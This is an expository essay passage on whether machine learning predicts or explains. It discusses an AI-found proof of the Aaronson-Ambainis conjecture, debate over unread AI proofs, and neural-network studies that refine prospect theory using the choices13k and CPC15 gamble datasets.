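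A theory that explains can still predict inaccurately. In the 19th century, astronomers found by measurement that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, which they could not have foreseen from the theory itself.

I don't think the two sides are as far apart as they sound, because Doboszewski and Elder's condition limits when testing is enough. Either the cases that matter must resemble the ones already tested, or a different method must be able to check the answer. The cosmologists in Hogg and Villar's example can't rely on either. Deciding whether a new case resembles the old ones also usually takes some theory. For example, a table of successful predictions made at ground level won't show that height matters to a falling apple and colour doesn't.

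### Proofs that people can follow

The machines discussed so far, including AlphaFold in Spinney's essay, all make predictions. By 2026 AI systems were also producing arguments. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports an AI-produced argument that settled a problem he and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones.

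Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long random string of 0s and 1s, and reads the string $T$ times. Earlier researchers had shown that its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most $2T$. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, however long the string. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives a small example with four bits:

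$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

Here $f$ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Reading $x_4$ alone narrows that to 0.1–0.4 or 0.6–0.9. An ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial is nearly constant, and can then estimate the quantum computer's output for most strings. If influential bits always exist, the ordinary computer needs only polynomially more readings than the quantum computer, so the quantum computer has no exponential advantage.

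Aaronson and Ambainis had worked out that much, but could not prove that the influential bits always exist. A research system at the startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence), using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote, but other experts had, and four of them had written an exposition of it.

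This matters for Spinney's question because her contrast between prediction and explanation is partly a contrast between what machines and people produce, and that second contrast no longer holds. PSI's system may be as opaque as AlphaFold, but its output is an argument that people can check and learn from without knowing how the system found it. ctwardy had imagined a different outcome, retelling a story in which advanced aliens' "proofs" turn out to be fast computer checks of every number tried so far. The new proof covers every polynomial of the relevant kind, including those that nobody will test.

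It doesn't show that predictors explain anything. A theorem is not a theory of nature, because mathematicians can settle a question by reasoning alone, while physicists have to test even a beautiful argument against observation.

Not all AI proofs are so easy to learn from. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The next day, Aaronson wrote on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems and could not read the paper without AI help. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release "industrial pollution" and argue that a proof becomes mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human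 skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results checked in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them.

These are good objections to calling a certificate an explanation. They don't apply to the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, which experts have read and rewritten in the way DeMillo and Lipton ask for. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson gives a practical reason to do the same for the other proofs: mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to do other things. He adds that people could instead leave the understanding to AI models as well. That would be closer to post-theory science than using AlphaFold is, because people would be giving up explanations they could have read.

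## Using machine learning to improve a theory of human choice

Tom Griffiths's search for gaps in prospect theory, which Spinney mentions, is a different kind of test from testing a network on planetary orbits. Researchers know which law the network should learn from orbits, but nobody has an equally good law of human choice.

### Three ways to value a gamble

The *expected value* of an option is its average payout over many plays, which equals the sum of each payoff $x_i$ times its probability $p_i$. A 10% chance of 100 dollars has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10 dollars, so someone who maximises expected value will choose it over a sure 3 dollars.

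*Expected utility* theory replaces each payoff with its subjective worth, $u(x)$. An extra dollar is usually worth less to people the more they already have. If utility is the square root of the payoff, 100 dollars are worth 10 and 3 dollars are worth about 1.73. A 10% chance of 100 dollars then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than that of a sure 3 dollars.

Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*, published in 1979, also replaces each probability with a subjective weight, $\pi(p)$. People tend to give small probabilities too much weight. If they treat 10% as though it were 19%, the gamble scores 0.19 × 10 = 1.9, which is more than 1.73. Expected value and prospect theory therefore predict the same choice here for different reasons, and telling them apart requires a variety of other choices.

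The theory also treats payoffs as gains or losses from some reference point and gives losses more weight. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, give the standard example: most people would rather get nothing than take an even chance of winning or losing 100 dollars.

The three formulas are closely related:

$$\sum_i p_i\,x_i \qquad\quad \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \qquad\quad \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,u(x_i)$$

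Prospect theory becomes expected utility theory if people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities, and expected utility theory becomes expected value theory if they also value payoffs in proportion to their size.

### Finding where prospect theory fails

In 2021 Peterson, Bourgin, Griffiths and colleagues compared these theories on 9,831 choice problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Their paper, *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, takes the problems from choices13k, a collection for which 14,711 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, chose between pairs of gambles.

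*SimBench* (2025) reproduces one of the problems. Machine A pays 26 dollars with 95% probability and otherwise costs 1 dollar. Machine B pays 21 dollars with 95% probability and otherwise pays 23. A has the higher expected value, 24.65 dollars against 21.10. Participants received only a tenth of their winnings as a bonus, and a negative result meant no bonus, so nobody could lose their own money. This is a limitation when testing a theory that treats losses differently from gains.

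To test expected utility, the team kept its formula but let a small neural network find the best curve for $u(x)$. The resulting model predicts roughly as well as any expected utility theory could on these data. The team then removed the theory's assumptions step by step to see how much the predictions improved. Accuracy here means the share of new problems in which a model correctly predicted which gamble most participants chose.

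| Model | What it can adjust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | The worth of payoffs | 81.41% |
| Learned prospect theory | The worth of payoffs and the weight of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Which of several such curves to use for a given pair of gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Anything | 84.81% |

The learned curves looked much like those that economists and psychologists had proposed. Extra money was worth less and less, and gains and losses counted differently. The curves gave small probabilities too much weight, but the excess was much smaller than in most applications of prospect theory. None of 21 other well-known theories predicted people's choices better than prospect theory.

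The unconstrained network predicted people's choices better than prospect theory, so the theory was missing something. A network that could assign any value to each gamble, but had no information about the other gamble, improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory had improved on expected utility. The improvement was largest when the network had both gambles as input. People apparently value a payoff differently depending on the alternative, whereas prospect theory gives a gamble the same value regardless of the alternative.

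The team then looked for the problems in which the classical theories did worst compared with the network. In many of these, one gamble was plainly better, or a likely loss was paired with a very uncertain option. The network's results showed that better predictions were possible and which choices a better theory would have to account for, though the network did not itself provide an explanation.

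### A model that people can partly read

Peterson and colleagues used these clues to build their "mixture of theories". It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also has two ways of treating probabilities, one that takes them at face value and one that exaggerates small ones. Two neural networks receive both gambles and set how much each curve counts. If one gamble is plainly better, the model ignores the curves and predicts that a fixed share of people, learned from the data, will choose the worse one.

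The mixture was 0.66 percentage points less accurate than the unconstrained network, a difference of fewer than 7 problems in 1,000. It had slightly lower squared error, the study's main measure, and needed less data. For these choices, then, people could have a more understandable model with almost no loss of accuracy.

Only part of the model is easy to understand. Anyone can plot and read its four curves, but networks still determine when each one is used. Peterson and colleagues found that the choice of utility curve depended mainly on the largest and smallest payoffs and on how much the payoffs varied. This describes when people seem to switch curves but doesn't explain why.

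This trade may be harder to make in other subjects. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths point out in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that finding a readable model can be much harder than finding an accurate one. Suppose a person buys a car if it has enough features from a private list, such as being electric, white or cheap. A researcher who sees only the decisions wants to recover the list. The general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. If the researcher allows each feature any weight, such as 0.37 for being white, a standard method quickly finds weights that fit. Given enough data, these weights will predict later purchases well, but they may not reveal which features are on the list.

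With datasets as small as those of earlier experiments, theories written by people tended to predict better than the networks. The networks did better only with much more data. Peterson and colleagues suspect that small experiments have kept psychological theories simple and that future theories will have to be more complex. Norvig expected the same of any science that deals with people. At some point such a theory would become too complex for anyone to understand, although the mixture has not reached that point.

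### Were the online choices typical?

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, tested whether models trained on choices13k also predict choices made in a laboratory. They compared choices13k with CPC15, a dataset from experiments with students at two Israeli universities. CPC15 has only 150 problems, too few to train a network from scratch, so the team used a method from Bourgin and colleagues. In this method, a network is first trained on the predictions of BEAST, a psychological theory that rivals prospect theory, for about 100,000 invented problems, and then adjusted to real choices.

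The table gives each model's typical error on new problems, in percentage points of people choosing a gamble. (These are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Thomas and colleagues report.)

| Model | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, fitted to laboratory choices | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| The same network with added noise | 12.0 | 12.4 |
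| Network trained on choices13k | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained design, trained on choices13k | 14.2 | 11.5 |

The errors in different columns are hard to compare, because only about 17 people answered each online problem and chance alone would move their average by several points. But within each column, the network trained on the same kind of participants did clearly better. The last row is a little unfair to Peterson and colleagues, because Thomas and colleagues included problems with hidden probabilities, which Peterson and colleagues' design cannot represent. The other network trained on choices13k had this information but transferred about as badly.

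The two groups differed most when one gamble was plainly better. One of the paper's examples has these options:

- Option A pays 12, 14 or 96 dollars with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%.
- Option B pays 12, 90 or 96 dollars with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%.

A offers at least as good a chance as B of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Economists say that A *stochastically dominates* B. In nearly all such laboratory problems, people chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

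Thomas and colleagues suspected that some online workers were not paying attention. They adjusted the network trained on students' laboratory choices by assuming that 27.6% of the workers guessed at random and the rest chose like the students but less consistently. If 95% of students pick the better gamble, the adjusted model predicts that about 76% of workers will. The adjustment removed more than half of the extra error on the online data. But the team chose the 27.6% to fit those data, so the improvement doesn't prove that anyone guessed. The laboratory is also not necessarily the better standard, because students there often fail attention checks too, and online workers did better in one comparison.

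This is a problem for the mixture of theories because it applies a fixed rule when one gamble is plainly worse than the other. Thomas and colleagues found that such pairs make up 16% of choices13k. The rule may partly describe how carelessly people answer online, and a mixture trained on the students would presumably have learned a different number. Peterson and colleagues had repeated their main findings with new participants, but recruited them online too.

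Guessing would pull every average towards 50%. It is less clear how guessing would make the value of a payoff depend on the other gamble, so the study's broader finding about context may well hold. Thomas and colleagues did not test the mixture on laboratory choices, and they do not settle whether models with more theory built in transfer better.

### Theory as an input to the machine

BEAST stands for "best estimate and sampling tools". According to this theory, people roughly estimate each option's expected value and also imagine how the options might turn out, in four different ways. Applied to the choice between a 10% chance of 100 dollars and a sure 3 dollars, they work like this:

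- Treating all outcomes as equally likely favours the gamble, which then seems to have an even chance of paying 100 dollars.
- Assuming the worst favours the sure sum, because the gamble may pay nothing.
- Looking only at the chance of winning something also favours the sure sum.
- So does avoiding immediate regret, since the gambler goes home with nothing nine times out of ten.

A person's choice depends on which of these they happen to use, how often, and some random error, with no curve that distorts probabilities.

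In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) report a contest to predict people's choices in 60 new problems. They scored each of the 20 entries by how many people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's better than the entry did. The winner, from a team that included Griffiths, scored 23.7. It was a machine-learning program whose inputs included BEAST's predictions and features based on BEAST's mechanisms. A model without machine learning came second with 22.7, a difference too small to mean much. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2.

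With so few problems to learn from, machine learning added little to a good theory, but it did much worse without one. The good theory in this case was BEAST, which scored about 15 on problems with known probabilities and no feedback. The better of two modern versions of prospect theory scored about 7. Other comparisons have had different results. *Beyond analytic bounds* describes a comparison of 58 published models in which a version of prospect theory best predicted individual people's choices.

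In the journal version of the contest paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the winning method, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices in experimental settings it had not been trained on, more accurately than directly reusing the choices people had made in other settings. Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on choices13k lacked this kind of transfer. Plonsky and colleagues also used the hybrid to improve the underlying theory, BEAST.

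### From gambles to games

In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach for choices whose outcome depends on another person. They collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 simple two-player games with two options per player. They scored theories on a scale from 0% (random guessing) to 100% (an unconstrained neural network).

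The classical prediction, a Nash equilibrium in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice, scored 22%. A model in which players think only one step ahead, make random errors and dislike risk scored 82%. The team then let neural networks adjust parts of this kind of model, such as how error-prone the players were, to each game. These hybrids scored up to 97%.

The main improvement came from recognising that people find their best option more reliably in some games than in others. Zhu and colleagues turned this into an index of game complexity, based on interpretable features such as how unequal the payoffs are. In a new experiment, players took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that scored as more complex, though the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. But the hybrid was trained only on people's choices, so response times and confidence were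 an independent test of the idea.

### Searching for formulas

Other researchers use computers to search for the theory itself. Hong, Fan and Wang (2026), in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk*, tested their method for doing this on choices13k. Their program combines and mutates formulas, keeping those that fit best for their length, while a language model suggests improvements. A formula that compares expected values reached 77.2% accuracy. A longer one that resembles expected utility reached 81.3%, and one that resembles prospect theory reached 82.4%. None matched the mixture's 84.15%, so the search did not find a short formula for the effect of context.

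Hong and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the program rediscovered the classical theories. The formulas have separate constants for gamble A and gamble B, whereas a person with one utility curve would apply it to both. The program also had a lot of help. It could multiply a list of payoffs by a list of probabilities and add up the results in one operation, which is already the formula for expected value. A standard search program that received the same information as up to 36 separate numbers had difficulty finding anything meaningful. The language model's training data also presumably included many descriptions of prospect theory.

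The role of existing theory is explicit in *OptScientist* (2026). Before the search for formulas in data from Plonsky and colleagues' contest, an AI agent used theories of decision-making to build candidate variables, including ones for risk and for how people perceive probabilities.

The same difficulty arises when language models explain choices in words. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model trained to write out its reasoning and then predict people's answers in choices13k. When a second model labelled the psychological ideas in that reasoning, it found prospect theory in 113 problems and expected utility theory in 19. The difference may reflect how people choose, or only how often prospect theory appears in the texts both models learned from.
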